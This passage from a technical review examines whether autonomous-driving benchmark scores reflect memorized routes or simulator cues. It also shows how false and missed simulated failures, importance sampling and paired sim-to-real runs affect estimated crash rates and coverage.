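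## Do high benchmark scores reflect driving skill or memorized routes?

A student that never slows down for parked vans can pass even a test in which a pedestrian steps out, if it has learned where this happens. CARLA's benchmarks make this possible because they reuse a small set of objects, and researchers usually train policies on the same types of scenario they test on. The events are also scripted. In the scenario where a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle, the parked cars always stand in an arrangement found nowhere else, so a policy can recognize the scenario before anything moves.

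Gerstenecker and colleagues found that their planner PlanT 2.0 had learned to slow down while the other car was still parked. CARLA times the car's departure by the ego vehicle's speed, so braking early delayed its departure. When the researchers moved the ego vehicle to less than 6 m from the parked car, the planner predicted driving on at 36 km/h. In its training data, the car had always pulled out before the ego vehicle got that close.

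A robotaxi may carry a detailed map of its service area, and a test can fairly include that map if the real car would have it with the same accuracy. A policy can also store road layouts in its network during training, which helps only on the streets it trained on. This is harmless if the car never leaves those streets, but it inflates a score meant to predict driving in new places. Memorizing where a scripted pedestrian appears doesn't help a real car even on familiar streets, because real pedestrians don't follow the script.

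### Driving without seeing the traffic

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) measured how much of a benchmark score depends on seeing the current scene. They started with DrivoR, a policy that turns the images from four cameras into 64 vectors summarizing the scene. They computed these vectors for the training drives and stored them with the car's position and heading. They then removed the camera input and retrained the planning part of the network to use the stored vectors.

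During a test, this version, MemoryDrivoR, retrieves up to ten memories from within 20 m of the car, each from a different drive. It also receives the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". In one of the benchmarks, NAVSIM, it receives the car's acceleration too. Most of the memories used in NAVSIM date from several weeks before or after the test drive. They can show lanes, crosswalks and how busy a place usually is, but not the vehicles, pedestrians and traffic light colors at the time of the test.

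| Input | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's own motion and command | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 |
| Same, plus a detailed map | 86.6 | 40.8 | Not reported |
| Same, plus memories | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| Same, plus current camera images | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |

Memories thus provide 88% of the benefit of cameras on NAVSIM v1 and 91% on NAVSIM v2, but only 47% on Bench2Drive. On NAVSIM v1, MemoryDrivoR outscores some well-known camera-based policies, including DiffusionDrive (88.0) and UniAD (83.4).

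NAVSIM makes this possible because it scores only a four-second path planned from one moment in a recorded drive. If the human driver was already braking for a red light, the car's speed and acceleration reveal this, and the memory of a crosswalk suggests where to stop. MemoryDrivoR also drives slowly where traffic is usually dense, which keeps its collision score close to DrivoR's (98.3 compared with 99.0). It loses points mainly for making less progress.

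Bench2Drive routes start from a standstill and last much longer, so the starting speed provides no clues. MemoryDrivoR completed 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction. These included all five routes on which a car merges from a highway ramp, because MemoryDrivoR had learned to always slow down before the merge. When another simulator, RealEngine, inserted extra road users into 21 scenes, MemoryDrivoR scored 28.1 and DrivoR scored 53.8.

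A high NAVSIM score is weak evidence that a policy reacts to traffic, since a policy that can't see any traffic scores nearly as well. These results don't show that DrivoR ignores traffic when it has cameras.

### Do policies with cameras memorize places?

MemoryDrivoR looks places up in an external store, but a policy with cameras might have memorized them during training. To test this, Löwens and colleagues removed all Pittsburgh drives from DrivoR's training data and evaluated it only in Pittsburgh. Its NAVSIM v2 score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. Leaving two of CARLA's towns out of training had almost no effect on its Bench2Drive score in those towns. The researchers concluded that memorized locations were unlikely to be the main reason for DrivoR's performance.

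Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) dispute this in *Don't Test Where You Trained*. They found that 89.6% of NAVSIM v1's test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. They split the data again so that this share fell to 0.2%, and trained each policy once on each split. They then compared the two versions of each policy on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on, though the version trained on the original split had often seen other drives through the same places.

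| Policy | Points lost with the new split | Where an original training drive had passed | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 (a gain) |
| DrivoR | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP, which has no sensors | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

If the new training data were simply worse, the policies should lose points everywhere. Instead, the three with sensors lost them almost entirely at places that the original training drives had covered. Ego-MLP, which can't recognize a place, lost little. (Latent TransFuser's gain elsewhere came from about ten drives in Singapore.)

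The policies' predicted maps are even more direct evidence of memorization. DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser use only current sensor data, yet after training on the original split they correctly drew roads outside every camera's view. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between DiffusionDrive's predicted road area and the true one was nearly the same out of view (0.65) as in view (0.66). With the new split, it fell to 0.48 out of view and 0.54 in view.

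Poh and colleagues also repeated the Pittsburgh test on recorded scenes. DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh but less than one point in the other cities. The earlier test used DrivoR, and some of its images were rendered from positions off the recorded path. It is unclear whether memorizing places helps with such images. The difference in policies can't fully explain why the two tests gave different results, because DrivoR also lost points on the new split. However, the team trained DrivoR only once on each split.

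The stronger test is to compare two versions on the same scenes, with separate results for places that training did not cover. In that test, DrivoR still scored 89.7 without training drives nearby, so memorized places account for only a small part of its NAVSIM score.

### Traffic cones as a cue

Familiar objects can matter more than familiar places. PlanT 2.0 works from exact object positions, so researchers can change one object and leave everything else alone. Their tests showed that the planner's avoidance of construction sites depended on the cones, wherever they stood. It swerved for a site in the opposite lane but ignored one in its own lane. When the researchers removed the cones behind the large warning sign there, the planned path went straight into the sign.

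The researchers also placed the car closer to the construction site. PlanT 2.0 did not plan the sharper turn this required, and its path hit the obstacle. The expert that supplied its training data had always changed lanes in much the same way. When the researchers raised the speed limit, PlanT 2.0 planned to stop closer to a crossing pedestrian. It doesn't receive the car's speed as an input and apparently infers it from the limit.

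Those tests examined single predictions. The same team then tested complete drives: Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA's Town 13. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic. One is a familiar CARLA route, and the other adds or alters something, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a parked car at an odd angle. There are 17 types of change. The researchers ran seven learned models and a rule-based expert on both versions:

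| Model | Success, familiar routes | Success, altered routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

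The learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8%. PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate of the learned models on the familiar routes and the largest drop.

The clearest result again came from the cones at the construction site. PlanT 2.0 had a perfect combined score of 100 for driving and success at the standard site, but zero without the cones, although it still received the exact position of the warning sign in its lane. It also swerved around a mailbox on the center line that did not block its path, probably because the mailbox stood where CARLA usually puts a cone. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, depended on the sign instead. When the researchers removed the sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to zero, while the score of SimLingo, which uses only a camera, fell from 76 to 56.

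The 100 pairs cover 17 types of change, an average of about six pairs per type, so the exact scores for any one type are uncertain. A fall from 100 to zero is still hard to explain by chance, and it is consistent with the earlier tests on single predictions.

### Wouldn't any learned system do worse?

Learned systems generally do worse on cases unlike their training data, and human drivers also make more mistakes in unfamiliar situations. A lower score on unfamiliar routes therefore doesn't by itself show that a policy memorized anything.

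Some of Fail2Drive's largest score drops are consistent with a lack of relevant training examples. For the four strongest models, the combined score fell by an average of 54% on routes that required behavior never demonstrated in their CARLA training, such as waiting 60 seconds at a fully blocked road. In several of these pairs of familiar and altered routes, the familiar route is just an empty road. The altered route is therefore harder as well as less familiar, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

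The models' performance dropped much less, by 7% on average, when they had to slow down for something unfamiliar. They still braked for most animals on the road, especially those with long, humanlike legs. This suggests that they had learned something more general than the appearance of CARLA's pedestrians.

The expert's small loss shows that the altered routes are solvable. But because the researchers had extended the expert to handle these scenarios, its loss doesn't indicate how much a good driver would lose on first seeing them. Human drivers in the same simulator would be a fairer comparison.

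The cone result is harder to explain as ordinary weak generalization. Removing the cones doesn't change the place, the traffic or the required lane change, and the planner receives exact positions, so perception can't be the cause. The planner also reacts to similarly placed objects that are irrelevant. These tests show that it learned to associate a pattern with a maneuver, regardless of whether its lane was blocked.

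### Why leading models fail simple turns

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, found a failure that at first looks like memorization. They collected 269 ordinary left and right turns from three photorealistic simulators, HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey. On NAVSIM, four leading models planned 86% to 95% of turns successfully. When these four and two others drove the 269 turns in the simulators, they passed 36% on average. Replays of the recorded human drives passed 88% to 100%, depending on the simulator. Collisions with other vehicles caused only about a tenth of the models' failures. More often, the car left the road or did not take the turn.

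NAVSIM turns are easier because they start from a position that a human driver reached, and about half start when the car is already turning. In the simulators, the model must deal with the results of its own steering. To find out where it went wrong, Gao and colleagues drove each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starts. Most models passed from some starts and failed from others on 23% to 41% of the turns, even though the place, road and required turn were the same each time. The runs looked similar until the junction, where the failing car's heading drifted.

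The researchers then changed the heading directly, rotating the car by 4° at the junction entry in turns that a model normally passed. One model then failed 3 of 17 turns, another 5 of 27 and a third 14 of 44, but only when they rotated the car in one direction, which differed between models. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. Rotating each planned path to compensate for the car's heading error rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued 3.

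Their explanation is therefore that the models correct small heading errors too little, which does not depend on memorized routes. Image artifacts don't seem to be the cause. When one model planned from recorded positions, its plans were wrong about equally often on real and rendered images (5 and 4 of 182 plans). The team's own policy also improved when it trained on situations it had reached by its own driving, each paired with a path back to the lane. Without those examples, the share of turns it passed was 9 to 15 percentage points lower, depending on the simulator.

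Five models passed an average of 64% of turns in their home simulator, the one their developers had used for training or reported results, and 36% in the other two simulators. This gap could suggest memorization, but three of the five had not trained on scenes from their home simulator. Their developers may still have chosen the versions that scored best there, much as NVIDIA's team did with PilotNet. For a fourth model, 46 of the 57 turns came from recordings kept out of its training, and the researchers could not check whether the other 11 did.

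*LaWanle* also describes a shortcut that location memory might explain. The researchers gave the model WA-JEPA a command to go straight in 300 NAVSIM scenes where the recorded drive turned, and it still planned the turn in 279. They attribute this to the camera images, which usually show where the road leads, but the images could also identify a place where training drives had turned. Repeating the test with a version of WA-JEPA trained on the new split by Poh and colleagues would help distinguish between the two explanations.

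### Controls that separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results:

| Control | Memorized places | Simulator-specific cue | Weak generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without drives near the test scenes, with equally varied data | Score drops at those places | Little change | Little change |
| Keep the place and task, but remove the suspected cue | Little change | Sharp drop | Drop depends on how unfamiliar the scene becomes |
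| Put the cue where it is irrelevant | No reaction | Policy performs the usual maneuver | Usually no reaction |

PlanT 2.0's normalized score on CARLA's long routes in Town 13 fell from 28.6 to 13.4 when the researchers left that town out of training. However, Town 13 had supplied almost 40% of the data, and they replaced it by repeating examples from the rest. The score may have fallen because the planner had not memorized the town's streets, because its training data was less varied, or both. A fairer control would replace the Town 13 drives with equally varied drives from other towns and test both versions somewhere neither had trained.

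Scripted events need a separate control, in which the tester changes when or whether the event happens. If a policy brakes for a parked car that never pulls out, it is reacting to how the scene is arranged rather than to the car's movement. Training can also vary the script. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) describes a generator that randomizes where CARLA events occur and how far the car drives before reaching them, to discourage such shortcuts.

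The cone tests alone can't show that the cue is specific to the simulator, because real construction sites usually have cones too. Training one version of the planner on standard construction sites and another on sites with varied signs, barriers and layouts would help test this. If only the first version fails without cones, the uniformity of CARLA's construction sites is the cause. Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend more varied obstacles, but they did not test whether these would remove the shortcut.

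## How do false and missed failures distort failure rates and coverage?

The number of failures that a search finds depends on the search as well as on the car. The crosswalk experiment returned 25 pedestrian-caused failures, the most that the researchers allowed. DriveFuzz found almost twice as many misbehaviors in the same software when its driving-quality score guided the search as it did without that guidance. Neither count measures how often the car would fail in traffic, because a search is designed to pick scenarios that a driver may meet once in a lifetime or never.

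A failure rate is the share of scenarios in which the car fails, so it depends on how often each scenario comes up. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose models to estimate the "probability of failure per scenario". This probability is well defined only if the tester states how to draw the scenarios. For example, Fremont and colleagues found that 2% of their simulations with a hesitating pedestrian were unsafe. Their program drew the pedestrian's starting delay evenly from 7 to 15 seconds, a distribution that real pedestrians don't follow. If the range had also included many delays at which the car had already passed, the unsafe share would have been lower for the same car.

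### From the real rate to the simulated one

Suppose that a tester does draw scenarios as often as they occur in traffic. Let p be the real failure rate, r the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces, and f the share of safe scenarios that fail in simulation. Real failures contribute r·p to the simulated rate. The other 1 − p of scenarios are safe in reality and contribute f·(1 − p), so

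p_sim = r·p + f·(1 − p).

Take p = 0.0001, r = 0.8 and f = 0.001. The simulator then gives the right verdict on 80% of the real failures and 99.9% of the safe scenarios. In a million scenarios, the results are approximately:

| | Fails in simulation | Passes in simulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real car fails | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Real car passes | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 998,920 | 1,000,000 |

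The simulated failure rate is 0.00108, over ten times the real rate, and only 7% of the simulated failures are genuine. Safe scenarios outnumber dangerous ones by 10,000 to 1, so even if the simulator wrongly reports failures in a very small fraction of the safe scenarios, these false failures outnumber the genuine ones.

False failures also hide improvements. If engineers halve the real failure rate to 0.00005, and r and f stay the same, the simulated rate falls by less than 4%, from 0.00108 to 0.00104.

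The two errors can also cancel out in the failure rate. With r = 0.8 and f = 0.00002, the simulated rate is 0.0001, which matches the real rate to four decimal places, but a fifth of the simulated failures are spurious and a fifth of the real ones are missing. A correct failure rate is therefore weak evidence that a simulator reproduces the right failures.

### Can a tester recover the real rate?

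Solving the formula for p gives

p = (p_sim − f)/(r − f).

With the correct values of r and f, this returns 0.0001. But suppose the tester believes that f is 0.0011 instead of 0.001. The formula then gives

(0.00108 − 0.0011)/(0.8 − 0.0011) = −0.000025,

which is impossible for a rate. If the tester instead assumes f = 0.0009, the estimate is 0.000225, more than twice the real rate. A 10% error in f is enough to make the result useless, because the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers. An error in r does less damage. Assuming r = 0.4 instead of 0.8 only doubles the estimate.

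Measuring f accurately enough would take more real driving than measuring p directly. Suppose the tester wants the estimate of p to have a standard error of 0.000025, a quarter of p's true value. The standard error of f then has to be about 0.00002, which requires comparing simulated and real verdicts in about 2.5 million randomly chosen scenarios. Counting failures in 160,000 real runs would achieve the same precision.

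The formula also uses fixed values for r and f, but both vary with the driving system and the scenario. A simulator that renders dark clothing badly may have a high f for a camera-based car and a low f for a car that relies on lidar, so values measured on one system may not apply to another.

### Importance sampling

Real failures are so rare that even a perfect simulator would need an enormous number of random runs. *Importance sampling* reduces that number by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and then giving each one less weight. If P(x) is the probability of scenario x in traffic and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimate is

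crash rate ≈ (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)·c(xᵢ), with w(x) = P(x)/q(x),

where n is the number of runs and c is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car on 1 drive in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 10% of those cases. The crash rate is 1 in 100,000 drives, and in 1,000 random drives, probably no pedestrian would step out. The tester instead makes a pedestrian step out in half of the drives. To correct for this, the tester gives each of those drives a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Out of 1,000 drives, about 50 end in a crash, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00001, which matches the true rate.

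In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose when simulated drivers should do something dangerous. These drivers normally follow a traffic model built from recorded driving. At each step, the network sets the probability that the most critical car nearby makes an adversarial move, such as cutting in. Most steps contain no danger and give the network no information about crashes, so the training method discards them. On a simulated two-lane highway, it discarded 99.78% of the steps.

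In that test, the car crashed in 0.32% of the accelerated runs, compared with about 1 in 6 million runs in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test. Estimating the rate to within 30% would have required 190 million runs of 400 m in ordinary simulated traffic, compared with about 91,000 in the accelerated test.

The method requires the test to include every kind of scenario in which a crash could happen. If the test tries some of them too rarely, the estimate will usually be too low. One training scheme that Feng and colleagues tried did underestimate the crash rate, and they replaced it.

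### Reweighting does not correct the simulator

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they have the same expected value as estimates from ordinary simulated traffic. They argue that this traffic can represent the real world because it is based entirely on recorded driving. The recordings help make the other cars' movements realistic, but they can't correct an error in the simulated tires, the camera images or the collision detector.

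In the pedestrian example, if the simulated brakes are so weak that the car hits the pedestrian in 30% of cases instead of 10%, the estimate becomes 3 crashes per 100,000 drives, while the true value is still 1. The weights are still correct, because they depend only on how often pedestrians step out. The estimate's 95% confidence interval is about 2.6 to 3.4 with 1,000 runs and 2.96 to 3.04 with 100,000 runs. The interval measures only the random error from using a limited number of runs, so adding runs makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

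Reweighting can even amplify the effect of a spurious crash on the estimated crash rate. The drives without a pedestrian make up half of the test but nearly all of real traffic, so each has a weight of about 2. If the car crashes in one of them because two parked cars overlapped at the start, that crash adds 2/1,000 = 0.002 to the estimate, or 200 times the true crash rate. A spurious crash in a drive with a pedestrian would add only 0.0000002. Engineers who have time to check only a few crashes should therefore start with those that have the largest weights.

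Replacing the simulated car with a real one removes some of these errors. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer supplied virtual traffic, and reached the same 30% precision after 156 and 117 tests. These tests used real brakes and tires but still simulated the other drivers.

### A crash rate for Autoware

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to test Autoware. After about 3,500 simulated trips around a test site in Michigan, it estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about a thousand times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles.

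*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic model in which simulated drivers make mistakes. For example, each driver has some probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjust the probabilities of different errors until the simulated mix of crash types resembles the real one. In the finished model, human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles.

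The close match with the real human rate is useful because a traffic model with far too many reckless drivers would fail this check. But the match shows only that simulated people crash into each other about as often as real people do. Autoware drove differently, sometimes stopping in a roundabout or at a green light, and the human crash rate provides little evidence of how real drivers would react to that.

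The estimate also leaves out perception errors, because the researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of all objects. They name the realism of sensors and of human behavior as the two main sources of the gap between simulation and reality. Leaving out perception errors would make the estimate too low, while overly aggressive traffic would make it too high. These simulation errors are unlikely to explain a factor of a thousand, so the conclusion that this version of Autoware was less safe than a human driver seems sound. The same errors matter far more for a system whose simulated crash rate is close to a human driver's.

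*TeraSim* (2025), an earlier study with the same traffic simulator, reported 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for Autoware and described this as 2,000 times the human rate. Most of the difference between "1,000 times" and "2,000 times" comes from the human crash rate used for comparison, which was 1.86 per million miles in the earlier study.

### How artifacts distort coverage

A test report usually also describes how much the tests covered. *Scenario coverage* is the share of a stated range of scenarios that the tests represent. If a tester divides pedestrian speed and crossing distance into 100 combinations and tests 90 of them, scenario coverage is 90%. *Failure-mode coverage* is the share of the system's distinct ways of failing that the tests have revealed, such as overlooking a pedestrian or braking too late for a car that cuts in. Failure-mode coverage is harder to measure because nobody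 knows how many ways of failing there are.

Spurious failures use up test runs, which leaves fewer for finding real faults. Suppose a search has 1,000 runs for the 100 combinations, and one combination contains a real fault that appears in 10% of its runs. With ten runs per combination, the search has a 65% chance of finding the fault. Now suppose an oversized collision shape causes false collisions in five other combinations, and the search spends 700 runs there. That leaves about three runs for each of the remaining 95, and the chance of finding the fault falls to 27%. Reported coverage can still be 100%, because every combination was tested.

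Spurious failures also add false entries to the failure map, the overview of where and how the system fails. If a search returns twelve groups of similar failures and eight of them are artifacts, the system seems to have twelve weaknesses instead of four. Engineers may take the long list as a sign that the search was thorough, even though it might have found only four of ten real weaknesses. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* calls spurious failures "false alarms" and the effect of missed failures "false confidence".

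Missed failures turn unsafe parts of the map into safe ones, and the damage can extend beyond the scenario tested. No tester can run every possible gap and speed, so a pass usually counts as evidence for similar scenarios too. Liu and colleagues make this assumption explicit in a second test, which works like a driver's license exam. They describe a cut-in by two numbers, the gap and the speed difference when the other car starts to change lanes. If the system passes a case c, the method also counts nearby cases as covered, within a radius of

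γ(c) = 1/δ(c),

where δ(c) is the risk of the case, based on how hard the car has to brake. An easy case therefore covers a large area and a hard case a small one. In the cut-in example, the researchers assume that the area around a passed case contains no hidden failure at all.

Counting a pass for neighboring cases is a reasonable way to spread a limited number of tests, but it relies on each pass being genuine. Autoware passed all 50 cases with a pedestrian at a crosswalk, each run three times, which earned it a pass for the whole range. Since it received exact pedestrian positions, these runs could not show whether its perception software overlooks people in dark clothing. If it does, all 50 areas contain that real failure. The ignored collisions that ICSFuzz found in CARLA would have a similar effect, because a test with a missed collision would count as a pass for neighboring cases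 too.

A false failure has the opposite effect here, because a single collision makes the system fail the whole category. With 150 runs and a false-failure rate of 0.001 per run, a perfect driver would fail the crosswalk test 14% of the time. At a rate of 0.01, it would fail 78% of the time.

Liu and colleagues report that Autoware failed 8 of 14 categories. Some of these failures would be hard to attribute to simulator artifacts alone, such as the collisions in 79% of runs with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Two others rest on far fewer collisions. Autoware collided in seven runs (2.6%) when it turned left across traffic and in six (2.8%) when another vehicle turned right. There is no evidence that these collisions were spurious, but a small simulator error could change whether Autoware passed either category.

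### Correcting only the errors that hurt

Engineers normally investigate crashes and ignore passes. If a crash turns out to be an artifact, they fix the simulator. Each fix may be justified, yet together the fixes can make the simulator's estimate of the failure rate less accurate.

Suppose the real failure rate is p = 0.0001, and a simulator reproduces a fraction r = 0.6 of real failures but also produces false ones at a rate of f = 0.00004. In a million scenarios, it reports 60 real failures and 40 false ones, so its total happens to match the true number of 100. The team examines all 100 reported failures and fixes every simulator artifact it finds. Nobody looks for the 40 real failures that the simulator missed, because those runs passed. The next test reports 60 failures, so the car seems 40% safer although nobody has changed it.

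| | Genuine failures reported | Spurious failures reported | Simulated rate | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fixes | 60 | 40 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| After the fixes | 60 | 0 | 0.00006 | 0.0001 |

The new list of failures is better for debugging because every entry is now genuine, but it is worse evidence of the failure rate. Deleting spurious failures from the results instead of fixing the simulator leads to the same bias.

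Some fixes also create new missed failures. If a car slides into a pedestrian because the simulated road is too slippery in one place, an engineer might raise the friction coefficient for the whole map. This removes the false crash but may also hide genuine crashes on other roads where the old value was right. A team under pressure to release a car may be quicker to blame the simulator than the software. If it wrongly dismisses 10 of the 60 genuine failures, the reported rate falls to half the real one.

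The bias would be smaller if engineers checked a random sample of passes as carefully as they check failures, but that takes much more work. In the simulator above, only about 40 of a million passes are wrong, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

### What the track tests measured

The track experiment by Fremont and colleagues is one of the few that compared simulated verdicts with real ones, and it checked passes as well as failures. This table sorts its 23 track runs by the verdict in simulation:

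| Verdict in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) | 3 (37.5%) |
| Safe | 5 | 15 | 1 (6.7%) | 14 (93.3%) |

Tests that failed in simulation were unsafe on the track far more often than the others, so the simulation results were clearly informative. But r, the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces, can't be read directly from the table, because the researchers chose the tests by hand. Simulated failures made up about a third of the track runs, compared with 2% of the original 1,294 simulations. Five of the six unsafe track runs (83%) came from tests that had failed in simulation, but this selection makes that figure an unreliable estimate of r.

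Suppose the percentages in the table applied to all 1,294 simulations. Then 2% × 62.5% = 1.3% of scenarios would fail both in simulation and in reality, and another 98% × 6.7% = 6.5% would pass in simulation but fail in reality. The real failure rate would be 7.8% instead of the simulated 2%, and the simulator would reproduce only 16% of real failures.

That figure isn't reliable either. Three of the five passing tests were deliberately close to failing, so they probably went wrong more often than a typical pass would. The sample is also tiny. Even if all 15 runs were independent, one unsafe run would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. Depending on the true rate, the simulator reproduces between 4% and 88% of real failures. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the passes, because there are so many of them.

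A test can also fail in simulation and on the track for different reasons. Fremont and colleagues traced the six unsafe track runs to four planning errors, one perception error and one wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk. The two tests that failed in simulation produced all three kinds of error on the track. A single scenario can therefore fail in several ways, and a simulation might show only one of them.

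### Correcting an estimate with paired runs

If a tester runs the same scenarios in simulation and in reality, the differences can correct a larger set of simulations. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use n such pairs and k additional simulated runs. Let F be the real result and G the simulated one. Their estimate of the real average is

average of (F − βG) over the pairs + average of βG over the additional runs,

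where β controls how much the simulations count.

Suppose the car keeps an average gap of 3.0 m to other vehicles in 100 real runs and 3.4 m in the matching simulations. In 1,000 additional simulations, the average is 3.2 m. With β = 1, the estimate is 3.0 − 3.4 + 3.2 = 2.8 m. The simulator overstates the gap by 0.4 m, but this error appears in both simulated averages and cancels out. The simulated averages still differ by 0.2 m because the 100 scenarios were slightly easier than usual, so the estimate is 0.2 m below the real average.

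The gain depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

(Var(F)/n) × (1 − ρ²·k/(k + n)).

Luo and colleagues tested this on real driving logs and a simulator that reconstructs the recorded scenes. To estimate the smallest distance to another vehicle at intersections, they used 138 pairs of real and simulated runs and 781 additional simulations. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. They would have needed 807 real runs to get the same precision without simulation. With a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated speed errors was only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%.

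The driving result may be unusually favorable. The same policy drove in the logs and in the reconstructions, so the simulated car probably stayed close to the recorded path, where reconstructed scenes are most accurate. The correlation could be lower for a new policy that takes a different path.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply a similar correction to robot arms, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses it for fine manipulation. Badithela and colleagues add the average difference between real and simulated scores to the simulated average, which amounts to setting β to 1. They needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials. Their confidence intervals remain valid however poor the simulator is, but they widen as it gets worse. In one example, the gap between simulation and reality was so large that adding simulations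 was no better than using real trials alone.

Both methods require the pairs to be a random sample of the scenarios the estimate covers, so Fremont's seven tests would not qualify. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that test data often over-represents interesting or dangerous situations and suggest that reweighting might help.

### When failures are too rare for pairs

Paired runs work well for measuring an average gap, because every run contributes to the estimate, but much less well for crashes. With p = 0.0001, a set of 10,000 pairs contains one real failure on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. If there is none, the real results are all zero, so the best β calculated from them and the corrected failure rate are also zero. The calculated variance is zero too, which makes the result look perfectly certain, even though 10,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a rate of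 up to 0.0003, three times the true rate.

Simulation also adds less than one might expect. For rare failures, ρ² is approximately r times the share of simulated failures that are genuine. In the first example of this section, that is 0.8 × 0.074 = 0.06. Suppose a tester wants a standard error of 20% of the real rate and can run unlimited simulations:

| Method | Real runs needed |
|---|---|
| Real runs only | 250,000 |
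| Simulator with r = 0.8 and f = 0.001, best β | 235,000 |
| Same simulator, β = 1 | 2,550,000 |
| Simulator with r = 0.8 and f = 0, best β | 50,000 |

The false failures remove nearly all of the simulator's benefit, even though it reproduces 80% of the real failures. With β fixed at 1, they make the estimate far worse than it would be without a simulator. Removing them would cut the real runs needed by 80%, to 50,000. That is still far more than a test track can handle, since Fremont and colleagues needed half a day for about 25 runs.

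Deliberately choosing which simulated runs to repeat on a track helps with false failures but not with missed ones. If the tester repeats 100 randomly chosen simulated failures, about 7 are real, which gives a rough estimate of r·p, the rate of real failures that the simulator reproduces. To find missed failures, the tester has to repeat simulated passes. Even if 1,000 of them all pass on the track, the rate of missed failures could still be as high as 0.003, 30 times the car's entire failure rate.

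A graded measure such as the smallest gap is useful even when there are few failures, but its average doesn't determine how often the car crashes. Suppose two cars' smallest gaps to pedestrians both average 3 m and follow a normal distribution, with values below zero counting as collisions. If the standard deviation is 0.8 m for the first car and 1 m for the second, the second crashes about 15 times as often. Luo and colleagues say their method doesn't yet cover such rare extremes.

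## How can a tester tell a genuine failure from an artifact?

After a search, the tester has recordings of simulated crashes but usually no real runs to compare them with. A sequence of checks can still narrow down the cause of each crash. The cheap ones come first, so that only a few crashes need a test track:

| Check | Result that suggests an artifact | What the opposite result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
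| Repeat the run unchanged | The crash rarely returns | A simulator bug can also repeat every time |
| Inspect motion and contact | An impossible speed, force or overlap before the crash | Possible values can still be wrong for this car or road |
| Apply an independent oracle | The true outlines never touched | An earlier error may have caused the contact |
| Shorten the time step | The crash disappears | Friction, images or traffic may be wrong |
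| Change the scenario slightly | None: an isolated crash may be an artifact or a rare fault | A crash that persists may come from an equally persistent error |
| Compare with a competent driver | None: this check identifies unavoidable crashes | An avoidable crash may still be an artifact |
| Run another simulator | The crash does not recur | Both simulators may share the error |
| Reproduce the crash physically | The real car passes repeatedly | The real car may fail for a different reason |

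A search may return hundreds of near-copies of one crash, so grouping them first saves work. *Dynasto* (2026) describes each crash by the relative position and speed of the two vehicles in the last eight steps, 24 numbers in all, and treats crashes with similar numbers as duplicates. *WM-Cov* also counts duplicates separately from valid failures. But similar crashes can have different causes, so the tester should diagnose more than one crash from a large group.

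### Checking the recording

Repeating the run about ten times gives a rough failure rate. A low rate may mean that the simulator is flaky or that the maneuver has almost no safety margin.

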